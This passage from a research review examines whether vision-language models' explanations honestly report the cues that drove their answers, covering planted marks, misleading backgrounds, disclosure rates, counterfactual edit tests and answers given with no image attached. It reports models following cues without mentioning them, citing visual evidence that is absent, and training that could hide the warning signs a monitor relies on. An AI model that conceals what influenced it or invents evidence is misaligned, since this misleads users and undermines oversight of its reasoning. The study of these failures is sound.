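| Llama 3.2V, 11B | 97 | 49 | 41 | 94 | 88 | 0 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95 | 36 | 94 | 94 | 87 | 0 |
| VLM-R1 | 93 | 29 | 83 | 85 | 89 | 0 |
| QVQ-72B | 96 | 62 | 88 | 93 | 85 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 96 | 85 | 87 | 93 | 86 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 86 | 81 | 81 | 76 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 90 | 70 | 92 | 87 | 0 |

The models trained by reinforcement learning lose most of their advantage on Waterbirds. Their stated reliance averages about 82%, compared with 71% for the instruction-tuned models and 89% for the two classed as supervised. So models that almost never admitted using a planted hint or a thicker box can write that a feature of the input influenced their answer.

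It is less clear whether these statements track the background's actual influence. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-CoT both lost 59 points when the background was misleading, but stated reliance was 67% for one and 94% for the other. Stated reliance was 87% for o4-mini, which lost only 11 points. Across all twelve models, the accuracy gap and stated reliance are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1), though twelve models are too few to be sure. A model that routinely cites habitat when it identifies a bird would score well on this measure even if the habitat rarely changed its answer. A better test would paste the same bird onto both backgrounds and count only the explanations of answers that changed.

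The CelebA result has the opposite weakness, because gender may have changed few answers. The accuracy gaps are at most 10 points, and VLM-R1 did better when gender was misleading. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the largest gap, with errors on 18% of the pictures where gender misleads and 8% of the others. If gender caused the whole difference, it caused more than half of the errors in the first set, yet none of the explanations included it as a reason. But the pictures are not paired, and the blond men's hair may just be harder to classify. The lack of any mention of gender is strong evidence of silent failures only to the extent that gender caused these errors.

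Many of the CelebA explanations mentioned gender, but GPT-4.1 seldom classed the cue as "discarded", presumably because it didn't count passing references such as "the woman's hair" as mentions.

### Do models admit what seems reasonable?

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest models admit using a cue when using it seems reasonable. A person might sensibly cite a hint, or a lake behind a bird, but would be unlikely to defend choosing an object because its box had a thicker outline. Gender is also a poor reason for calling someone's hair blond. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and say they have no theory of why models admit some cues more often than others.

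The cues also differ in how noticeable they are and how easily a model can describe them. A lake can fill half the picture, while a thicker outline may be too slight for the model to name. This would explain most of the ranking on the depth questions without assuming that reasonableness matters. It does not explain the CelebA results, where many models recognised the person's gender and wrote it down. If gender did influence those answers, something else kept the models from citing it as a reason.

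Another possibility is that a model mentions a cue when the cue affects the answer through the chain of thought. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added misleading objects to pictures, such as a birdcage to a picture of a vehicle, and listed the visual details that models mentioned in their reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right more than 97% of the time when less than 20% of these details belonged to the added objects, but its accuracy was close to zero when more than half did. Preventing the final answer from drawing on the words about the added objects improved accuracy, so those words contributed to the errors. A background could work the same way if the model writes that the bird is standing by a lake and then infers from that sentence that it is a waterbird. A thicker box might change the answer without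 going through the chain of thought.

A text-only experiment separates reasonableness from visibility more cleanly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace that told it to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein. The reason was either plausible (pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name) or extreme (he was human and the model hated humans). The researchers then asked why the name was missing, and counted how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own:

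| Model | Plausible reason disclosed (%) | Extreme reason disclosed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2 | 1.0 |

Both reasons were explicit sentences in the same place, so neither was harder to notice or put into words. The result supports the idea that the acceptability of a reason affects whether a model reports it. However, the extreme reason was hateful as well as unreasonable, and models learn to avoid hateful statements. Mentioning a thick outline isn't offensive, so the planted image cues may have a different explanation.

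Arcuschin and colleagues found a related pattern in the text model Grok 4.1 Fast. Its responses cited applicants' demographic background as a point in their favour for university admission but called it irrelevant in loan decisions, in line with the cue's differing acceptability in the two tasks. Mentions of one race-related feature appeared in 67.5% of Grok's ordinary responses but only 6% of GPT-4.1's, so what counts as reasonable to mention depends partly on the model.

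Waterbirds would allow a direct test with images. An experimenter could show models the same pictures with and without an instruction to ignore the background, like the one in the prompts of *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*. The background would be equally visible in both conditions, but relying on it would be acceptable only without the instruction. If the models followed the background nearly as often when told to ignore it but stopped admitting it, that would strongly support the hypothesis. Bae and colleagues ran part of this experiment when they told four reasoning VLMs to base their answers on the bird itself. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 4.0 points, and the reasoning mentioned fewer details of the background. To complete the test, one would have to check whether the explanations for the remaining background errors still mentioned the background.

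### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Models sometimes argue for one object in their chain of thought and then choose the other. In one example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, a model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. The researchers call such reasoning inconsistent. They used GPT-4.1 to detect contradictions and sudden reversals, excluding cases where a model only double-checked its work. They also counted mismatches between an answer and its option letter, so some inconsistencies may be simple slips.

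On the depth questions, inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue favoured the wrong object. When the instruction-tuned models reasoned inconsistently, they usually did not mention the cue. A reader could therefore treat a contradiction as a sign that something outside the stated reasons had influenced the answer, even without being able to tell what it was.

Inconsistencies are a less useful warning for image cues because they were rarer with them than with text cues. They were also rare on Waterbirds and CelebA. This may be because a written hint conflicts with a description the model has already produced, so both appear in the text, while a visual cue may change the description itself. If a thicker box makes an object seem closer, the model will describe it as closer and choose it, and the reasoning will look sound.

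A model's reasoning can also contradict its answer when the model resists a misleading influence. Zhao and colleagues started the reasoning of five open VLMs with a false statement about the picture. Some models still chose the right answer, although their reasoning went on to support the wrong one. The models that resisted best were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. A monitor that flagged every contradiction would therefore flag many correct answers.

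Developers could train models to avoid these contradictions. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning agreed with that answer, which helped preserve consistency. When they combined this reward with training examples that included both helpful and misleading captions, the model tended to follow the helpful captions instead of learning to judge which captions fitted the picture. The reward required the reasoning to support the answer but not to name what had influenced it, so such training could remove the contradictions that serve as a warning sign without getting the model to mention the cue.

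## Naming a misleading mark and following it anyway

A model that mentions a misleading cue gives the reader a chance to catch an error, but it may still make the error. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that name a misleading cue are also better at resisting it, measuring both on the same pictures. If they were, developers could treat explanations that name such cues as a sign of more reliable answers. In the main comparison, however, a VLM became much more likely to name the cues but made slightly more errors.

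### One scene under several cues

The main task uses synthetic pictures of coloured polygons. In one example, the model must name the colour of the eight-sided polygon, and the correct option is purple. The researchers left the polygons, the question and the options unchanged and added a cue pointing to one option. The cue was a set of marks in the image, a written suggestion, or both. They also used recoloured photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and questions about art style and visual similarity from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception.

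The polygon questions have five options, so a model that misjudges the colour can pick any of four wrong answers. An error counts as targeted only if the model picks the wrong option that the cue points to. The BLINK questions have two options, so every error on them is targeted.

The researchers compared conditions only on scenes where the model answered correctly without cues and gave a usable answer in both conditions. Another language model then judged whether each explanation referred to the marks or to the written suggestion. On a sample that two people also labelled, its judgments matched the final human labels in 54 of 55 cases for image cues and all 58 for text cues.

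Let F be 1 if the model chose the endorsed wrong option and 0 if it resisted. Let A be 1 if the explanation acknowledged at least one cue, even to reject it, and 0 otherwise. Over n scenes, the two main measures are:

- targeted-error rate: TFR = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ
- silent-failure rate: SFR = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(1 − Aᵢ)

They are related by

SFR = TFR × [1 − P(A = 1 | F = 1)]

The silent-failure rate can fall because the model makes fewer targeted errors or because it acknowledges a cue more often when it makes them, but only making fewer errors makes its answers more reliable.

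### Fewer silent failures without fewer errors

Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 50 eligible polygon scenes. It made 44 targeted errors when only the marks were misleading, and 49 when a misleading written suggestion endorsed the same option. Silent failures fell from 40 to 6:

| Outcome | Marks only | Marks and text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, acknowledged | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, unacknowledged (silent failure) | 40 | 6 |
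| Resisted, acknowledged | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, unacknowledged | 3 | 1 |

When both cues were present, the model gave the wrong answer every time its explanation named a cue. A developer who tracked only the silent-failure rate would have seen it drop from 80% to 12% and might have concluded that the model had become safer.

The drop in silent failures is much better established than the rise in errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 56 to 80 percentage points for the drop and from 2 to 18 for the rise. Errors rose by a net five scenes, and even if no scene changed in the other direction, an exact McNemar test would give p ≈ 0.06. But the model had 44 errors to correct, so its errors could have fallen substantially if it had resisted the marks it acknowledged.

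The researchers also tried a written suggestion from an earlier annotator, with a warning that it might be wrong. Across 49 scenes, silent failures fell from 39 to 5, but targeted errors stayed at 43. The model mentioned the source of the suggestion much more often but still followed the suggestion as often as before.

Counting a mention of either cue also hides how often the model left out the marks. Of the 49 explanations for targeted errors under both cues, 35 named only the text, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. Only 8 therefore mentioned the marks, in line with earlier findings that models report text cues more readily than image cues. Without the text, the marks had misled the model on at least 43 of these 49 scenes, including at least 29 of the 35 where its explanation named only the text. A reader who discounted the text suggestion would still not know about marks that could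 have produced the same error.

### Other models

The table counts targeted errors and silent failures for all four open models that Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested, first with misleading marks only and then with misleading text added:

| Task and model | Scenes | Targeted errors | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 → 49 | 40 → 6 |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 → 24 | 2 → 0 |
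| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 → 33 | 4 → 0 |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 → 16 | 7 → 11 |
| COCO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 → 57 | 19 → 49 or 50 |
| COCO, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 2 |
| COCO, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 → 27 | 12 → 14 |
| COCO, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 → 24 | 7 → 23 |

Targeted errors rose in every row. Silent failures fell for three of the four models on polygons but rose for all four on COCO, so the main result's combination of more targeted errors and fewer silent failures is not universal. Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest example of a model acknowledging cues without resisting them. With both cues on the polygon scenes, all 48 of its explanations mentioned a cue, but it still followed the cues in half of those cases.

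Within a single condition, models usually resisted the cue less often when they acknowledged it. The pooled results showed this pattern in 11 of 12 conditions, but only three remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and leaving out one model reversed the direction in six. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception in the main comparison. With marks alone, it resisted in 3 of the 7 cases where it mentioned them and in 3 of the 43 where it didn't.

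Tests of three small commercial models also showed that how often a model mentions misleading cues can vary separately from how often it follows them. Under both misleading cues on COCO, Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned a cue in 40 of 49 explanations and GPT-6 Luna in 4 of 48, yet Claude followed the cues only twice and GPT never did. On BLINK, Claude followed the cues on 19 of 21 questions and GPT on 19 of 22. Claude acknowledged a cue in 15 of those 19 cases and GPT in none. The samples are small and the test procedures differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models.

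### Asking for evidence first

Asking a model to set out its evidence may not stop it from following a misleading cue. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested an evidence-first prompt that asked the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes with both cues, the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's silent failures from 6 to 0, but targeted errors stayed at 39. On 65 COCO scenes, targeted errors rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

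Across 12 combinations of model and task, targeted errors increased in seven, stayed the same in two and decreased in three. Silent failures decreased in only four and increased in five. So the prompt did not reliably produce the requested disclosure or improve the answers.

Whether a model reasons before or after answering may be part of the problem. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs photographs from the Middle East and North Africa and asked them to judge one true statement and two plausible false ones about each. Models that had recognised the true statement often accepted a false one more readily when they had to reason before answering, especially in Arabic. Answering first and then justifying the answer generally reduced this error. The false statements were not cues added to an otherwise fixed question, so the comparison with evidence-first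 prompting is only suggestive.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that telling models to look for hints and report them could make them more likely to follow misleading ones. On text-only questions, models followed misleading hints in 53.2% of trials with this instruction and 29.5% without it. They also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. But Mehta detected these reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a reply saying that no hint was present could have counted as a false report. The trials with and without the instruction also used different questions, which may partly explain why models followed misleading hints more often with it.

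*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) provides weak evidence in the other direction. It examined anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, in seven text models. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly on all five test items, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

### What the added text changed

Rahimiakbar and colleagues chose their main comparison after the experiments, without a dated analysis plan. When they corrected for all 24 contrasts, the interval for the increase in targeted errors included zero. The comparison is still a counterexample to the idea that models that mention misleading marks more often also resist them more, but it is not a good estimate of how often that idea fails. The open models are also small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

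Adding text to the marks gave the model a second reason to choose the wrong option, one that was already in words and easy to repeat. Errors may have increased because the combined cue was stronger, and acknowledgment may have increased because the new cue was easier to mention. The comparison does not imply that mentioning a cue makes a model follow it.

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, used maths problems that appeared entirely in the image and added misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed answer, to either the prompt or the image. For most hints, the location made little difference to the models' answers or to how well another model could detect the hint's influence from the chain of thought. This suggests that models may leave marks unmentioned because marks aren't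 words, rather than because they are in the image.

The models may also have failed to recognise the marks, a possibility Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test. One possible check is to ask a model afterwards whether it noticed the mark, as Mehta did with hints in a text-only experiment. In the ordinary condition, models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials but, when asked afterwards, said they had noticed it in 99.4%. Mehta acknowledges that the question itself may have prompted some of these answers. A VLM version would also need to ask about unmarked pictures, to see how often a model claims to have noticed marks that aren't there.

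### Can an incomplete explanation be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation can be faithful even if it does not mention a cue. In their view, the usual test, which counts such omissions as unfaithful, measures "verbalized sensitivity to a known intervention". This is useful to know, but it is not the same as whether the explanation matches the computation.

Part of their argument rests on sampling. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question in text-only tasks and kept those that led to the hinted answer. If c of these n chains mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen chains does so is

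faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a hint attributed to a professor, the average for Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with k as evidence that many single explanations are merely incomplete.

Sampling many explanations does not help someone who reads only one. If a model mentions a hint 10% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, but nine in ten explanations still omit the hint. The judge that identified mentions was also unreliable. On 100 examples labelled by hand, it found only 31% of the real mentions and wrongly reported a mention in 11% of the other cases. Over many samples, these false reports can inflate the measured chance of at least one mention.

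The hint most like a visual mark was a set of black squares beside the suggested option. For most of the models, taking extra samples barely increased the chance that they would mention the squares. The sampling argument is therefore weakest for the kind of cue that VLMs most often fail to mention.

The causal part of the argument is stronger. Let x be the question without the hint and c the chain of thought it produces, and let x_h and c_h be the versions with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

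- direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct effect by adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning, and the indirect effect by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning written under its influence. They found indirect effects even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, and for the black squares these were generally larger than the direct effects. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that the influence of such unmentioned hints built up gradually. As the researchers moved longer opening parts of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model chose the hinted answer more often.

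VLMs show a similar dependence on their written reasoning. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) had a user assert a wrong answer to questions about images. When the researchers gave the models back the reasoning those models had written without this pressure, 79.2% of the swayed answers on a set of visual maths problems became correct again.

Reasoning may help simply because it contains the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues started Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies with different texts on 50 COCO scenes with misleading cues. The model got 3 right with its original reasoning, 30 with reasoning from the cue-free picture, and 38 with only the answer it had given to the cue-free picture. When they removed the answer from the cue-free reasoning, it got only 1 right. The text before an answer can therefore change it even when the reasons in that text don't cause the change.

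Tests that ignore whether the explanation mentions the cue also have problems. One common measure removes steps from a chain of thought and treats a larger change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that this measure tended to rank explanations in the opposite order from human annotators. A model that has really solved a problem can often work out a missing step again, so its answer changes less. Human annotators cannot see the model's computation, but the reversal also appeared in a test where the experimenters had planted the hints.

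The objection does not affect the main result of Rahimiakbar and colleagues, because that result compares what the model chose with what its explanation mentioned. Neither count depends on whether leaving out a cue makes an explanation unfaithful. The silent-failure rate is also still a valid measure of how often a reader gets no warning that the answer followed a cue. It cannot show that the rest of the explanation was invented or had no part in producing the answer.

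A false description also cannot be excused as incomplete. In the polygon example, the model correctly called the polygon purple without cues, but called the same polygon red when the marks indicated red. If the marks altered how the model processed the colour, "red" may faithfully report the information the model used to answer. It would still be wrong about the picture, and the reader would have no indication that the marks were involved.

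## Editing the evidence that a model cites

In the experiments with hints, marks and backgrounds, researchers chose a cue and then checked whether the explanation mentioned it. A test can also start from the explanation. If a model's explanation for recognising a stop sign cites the sign's eight-sided shape, an experimenter can change the shape and ask again. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) introduced this method, abbreviated EDCT, in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) revised and expanded it in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. EDCT changes only what the model named, whereas other tests replace the whole image during reasoning or mask the regions that a heat map marks.

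The idea comes from a text-only test by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues. As Parcalabescu and Frank describe it, the test built a new input from the reasons in an explanation and checked whether the model still made the same prediction. It needed hand-written rules for each dataset. EDCT doesn't need them because image-editing tools now follow written instructions.

### From the explanation to an edited picture

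The 2026 version has six steps:

1. The researchers ask a VLM a question about an image and then, in the same conversation, ask for its reasons. The explanation is therefore post hoc.
2. A language model extracts the visual concepts that the explanation gives as support, such as "oval shape of a ball". The researchers keep at most two, ranked by their importance in the explanation.
3. The language model writes an instruction that specifies what to change and what to keep, and an image editor carries it out.
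4. A program checks that the edit stayed local.
5. The VLM answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its answer again.
6. A language model judges the new answer and the new explanation.

For the check in step 4, one model finds the target object and another outlines it. The program then aligns the original and edited images and computes the share of pixels that changed inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if more than 10% changed inside and less than 30% changed outside. The researchers retry each failed edit once, which fixes about a fifth of the failures, and exclude the rest. The 30% limit is generous, but on a sample of 128 edits, the program's results matched two human annotators' judgments of validity in 89.8% and 95.3% of cases.

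The judge gives two marks for each edited concept i. Answer consistency, ACᵢ, is 1 if the new answer fits the edited picture and 0 otherwise. Explanation faithfulness, EFᵢ, is 1 if the new explanation relies on evidence that is still valid after the edit. The counterfactual consistency score is the average product over k concepts:

CCS = (1/k) Σ ACᵢ · EFᵢ

A concept scores 1 only if both the answer and the explanation pass. In the researchers' main example, a model attributes its answer to the strings of a racket. The editor replaces the strings with a solid surface like that of a paddle. The model gives the same answer and still cites the strings, so both fail and the concept scores 0. If the explanation had also named a concept that scored 1, its overall score would be (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

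In another example, a model called a cat a domestic shorthair because of its coat. After the editor gave the cat Siamese markings, the model changed its answer to Siamese and cited the darker ears, face and tail. This earned a score of 1.

The judge receives the editing instructions and the VLM's answers and explanations, but not the pictures, so it infers from the instructions what the edited picture should contain. If the editor did something slightly different, the judge may mark a correct description as wrong.

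### When other evidence supports the same answer

Under the 2025 paper's criterion, a minimal change to any concept that an explanation cites as decisive must change the output in a predictable way. This is too strict when a picture contains several pieces of evidence for one answer. For example, if a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, "car" is still the right answer after the headlights are removed.

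The 2026 version therefore distinguishes necessary from sufficient evidence. A concept is necessary if changing it, with everything else fixed, leaves the original answer unsupported. The remaining evidence is sufficient if it still supports the answer. Here the tyres and windscreen are sufficient without the headlights, so an unchanged answer gets full marks for consistency. The new explanation can mention that the headlights are missing, or rely on the tyres and windscreen, but if it still cites the headlights, the score is 0 even though the answer is right.

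These definitions describe the picture, and Ding and colleagues say explicitly that they do not describe the model's computation. As a result, a model that recognised the car only from the road under it could still answer "car" after the edit, now citing the tyres and windscreen, and score 1 although none of the parts it named had influenced it. Editing all three parts would make the test harder, but the limit of two concepts always leaves at least one part unedited.

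EDCT can also penalise an explanation that correctly identified what influenced the model's answer. Suppose the model calls the car a shed once the headlights are gone. The headlights evidently mattered, as the model had claimed, but the new answer gets no marks because EDCT requires a correct answer for the edited picture. Its score therefore combines how well a model perceives the change with how well its explanation adjusts to it. Javadov and colleagues avoid this problem because their test of behavioural faithfulness does not require the model's behaviour to be correct.

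### Six models on EDCT-Bench

The 2026 study introduced EDCT-Bench, a set of 300 image-question pairs. It includes 160 pairs from OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge; 80 from DriveLM, which covers driving scenes; and 60 from 3DSRBench, which tests spatial relations. The researchers chose pairs that would produce detailed explanations and respond to edits, so the scores are not estimates of how often explanations fail in ordinary use.

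| Model | Answer consistency, one edit | Explanation faithfulness, one edit | Overall score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38–0.49 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.41–0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42–0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45–0.57 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.65 |

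Even the best model failed about 40% of the time. Every model did worst on spatial relations, where scores ranged from 0.22 for Gemma3-27B to 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size did not reliably predict performance, since the smaller Qwen model scored slightly higher than the larger one, though their intervals overlap.

Answers passed more often than explanations in all six models, by 5 to 16 points after one edit. In some cases, then, the answer fitted the edited picture while the explanation still relied on evidence that was gone. The most informative of these are the cases where the answer changed correctly, because the model must have detected the edit in some form. Where the answer rightly stayed the same, as with the car, the model may have missed the edit. The published scores do not separate these two kinds of case.

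The scores also depend on which language model extracts the concepts and judges the results. When GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B in this role, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54. Changing the image editor moved it by only about 0.01. In the 2025 paper, which used 120 OK-VQA items and five models, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B in this role lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop about as large as its lead over the runner-up. Because the same language model does both jobs, replacing it changes both the edits shown to the VLM and the scoring.

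Some of the shift may be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.58 over five runs of the benchmark with the same settings, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Neighbouring models in the table are too close to rank, and each model is also tested on different edits, because the edits depend on what it cited. The marking looks reasonable, though the evidence for this covers only how the judge reads the responses. Two people agreed with each other on 88 of 100 edited concepts, and the automatic score matched them on 83 of those 88.

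### Failing to see the edit

A model can fail EDCT because it misreads the edited picture. Ding and colleagues suggest this may have happened with the racket, or that the model may have relied on what rackets usually look like. In either case, the model might take the solid surface for strings and then accurately report that strings were its reason, even though the edited picture shows none.

In the researchers' own fine-tuning study, a model did much worse on edited pictures than on the originals. They changed the number of wheel axles on a vehicle in 48 driving pictures and asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many axles there were. Accuracy was 69.0% on the originals and 34.5% on the edited pictures. Neither percentage is possible with one answer for each of 48 pictures, but both are possible with 29, so they may come from a subset. The initial training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts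 the right answers, was 0.1792 on the originals and 0.7124 on the edited pictures.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, and its attention became more concentrated on the axles in the held-out examples they show. They conclude that the edited pictures provide a strong training signal. But the model gave no explanations in this study, and the researchers did not measure its consistency score after training. It is still unknown whether such training makes explanations more faithful.

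Studies of counting have found the same weakness on a larger scale. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo and a fifth leg to mammals, among other changes. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the original pictures correctly but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the edited ones, giving the familiar answer 75.70% of the time.

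Newer models still make these errors. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 VLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair showed the usual number of some part, and the other showed an unusual number, such as four ears on a rabbit. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the usual pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the edited pictures, the models gave the usual number.

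Models in that study gave the usual number for 64–67% of the pictures with parts removed, but only 22–36% of those with parts added. Removing a car's headlights may therefore be a harder test than adding something to the car, however good the model's explanations are. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points.

It is less clear that the models detect the change internally but don't use it. When Alzahrani and colleagues increased 14 open models' attention to the relevant parts, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average, which suggests that some of the needed information was available but underused. However, the gain is small, and they chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

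Helping models locate the evidence has mixed effects. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave models crops and enlarged views of the edited region. These helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had weak or negative average effects on several open models. Without this help, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on original pictures to 46.7% on edited ones. The prompts in this experiment reminded models of what is usually true, so ordinary questions might cause fewer errors.

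An extra question, which EDCT does not include, could help separate misperception from misreporting. After the racket test, an experimenter could ask whether the racket has strings. If the model says the surface is solid but still cites strings as the reason for its answer, a failure to see the edit can't be the whole explanation.

A failure still helps someone decide whether to rely on an explanation. In one example, a model identified a sport as rugby and called the oval ball the most important sign. The editor replaced it with a round football, and the model again answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval. Other parts of the scene might still have suggested rugby, so the unchanged answer alone does not prove that the first explanation was false. But the second description cannot have come from the shape of the ball in the picture, which is reason to doubt that the model used the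 shape the first time.

### Passing without having used the evidence

Ding and colleagues treat EDCT as a way to find inconsistencies, and say that passing means only that the tested edits revealed none. A model that describes every new picture accurately can pass even if its descriptions are unrelated to how it reaches its answers.

EDCT also doesn't edit cues that the model didn't mention. In the earlier example, a model identifies a waterbird by its lake but cites its webbed feet. EDCT would edit the feet and leave the lake. If the bird's bill still supported the answer, the model could then answer "waterbird", cite the bill, and pass. Tests that plant or move a cue can catch this failure, but only for cues that the researchers thought to test. The two approaches therefore complement each other, but both miss uncited cues that nobody suspected.

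### Scores that leave the picture unchanged

Checking an explanation against the original picture is simpler than editing it. He and colleagues proposed two scores of this kind, both between 0 and 1:

- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's visual details that another VLM confirms. A language model turns each detail into a yes-or-no question, and the VLM answers it from the picture.
- Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation singles out the chosen answer. The method masks the answer options in the explanation, estimates the probability that the remaining text implies each option, and divides the chosen option's probability by the sum for all options.

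Visual fidelity was 0.50 for the photograph that a model wrongly said was taken at noon. The masked explanation implied "noon" with probability 0.98, but it also implied the correct answer, "afternoon", with probability 0.72. The probability was 0.01 for "morning" and close to 0 for "dawn". Contrastiveness was therefore about 0.98/1.71 ≈ 0.57, and the product of the two scores was about 0.29.

Across three models and three datasets, this product averaged 0.161 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. For the best of three earlier text-only scores, the difference was 0.100. A human check found that the questions and the VLM's replies to them were each about 95% accurate. A low product therefore gives some warning that an answer may be wrong. But neither score tests what influenced the answer, so the waterbird explanation could score perfectly on both.

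*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar check to chains of thought. A VLM judge separates the steps that describe the picture from those that reason about it, and marks each description as accurate or not. The paper calls this accuracy "visual faithfulness", although it doesn't measure what influenced the answer. The accuracy of the descriptions was only weakly related to whether the final answer was right.

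### What explanations do to users' trust

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) removed the colour from the pictures that a system received, while participants saw the same pictures in colour. They chose questions that the system answered correctly with colour and wrongly without it. When asked what season one photograph showed, a system that received only the grey version answered "fall" and cited green trees. The input contained no colour, so the green must have come from a guess about trees or from the rest of the scene.

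Half of the 160 participants saw explanations with the answers, and half saw only the answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who saw explanations gave this system's ability to recognise colours in photographs an average rating of 2.36, compared with 1.73 from those who saw only answers. Both ratings are low, so participants noticed that something was wrong, but the explanations still improved their opinion of an ability that the experimenters had disabled. The systems were older and trained to produce explanations like those people write, so current VLMs might affect users differently.

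He and colleagues tested whether their scores could counter such misplaced trust. Without seeing the picture, participants judged whether an answer was right from the question, the answer and the explanation. For each of two datasets, 30 people gave 300 judgments in every condition. On questions about everyday photographs, showing participants the product of the two scores made their judgments 11.1 percentage points more accurate and reduced the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points, excluding "unsure" responses. Random numbers did not help in the same way, so the benefit depended on what the scores measured.

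Participants did about equally well when the same number was labeled as the other score or as the AI's confidence. They seem to have used the number as a general sign of whether to believe the answer, which is reasonable for that task but doesn't require understanding why the model gave that answer. Ding and colleagues did not run a comparable study with EDCT, so it is unknown whether users would trust a model more appropriately after seeing it call a round ball oval.

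## Whether the image was used at all

EDCT changes one detail of a picture and checks whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. A cruder test leaves out the picture. If a model still answers and cites visual evidence, then a detailed visual explanation does not guarantee that the model used an image.

### Answering without a picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent VLMs 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, including X-rays, paintings and satellite photographs. When asked which celestial object the image showed, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars and described a white polar ice cap, GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and cited its rings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon and cited its cratered highlands. The researchers call such an answer a mirage because it describes nonexistent visual input without expressing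 uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing.

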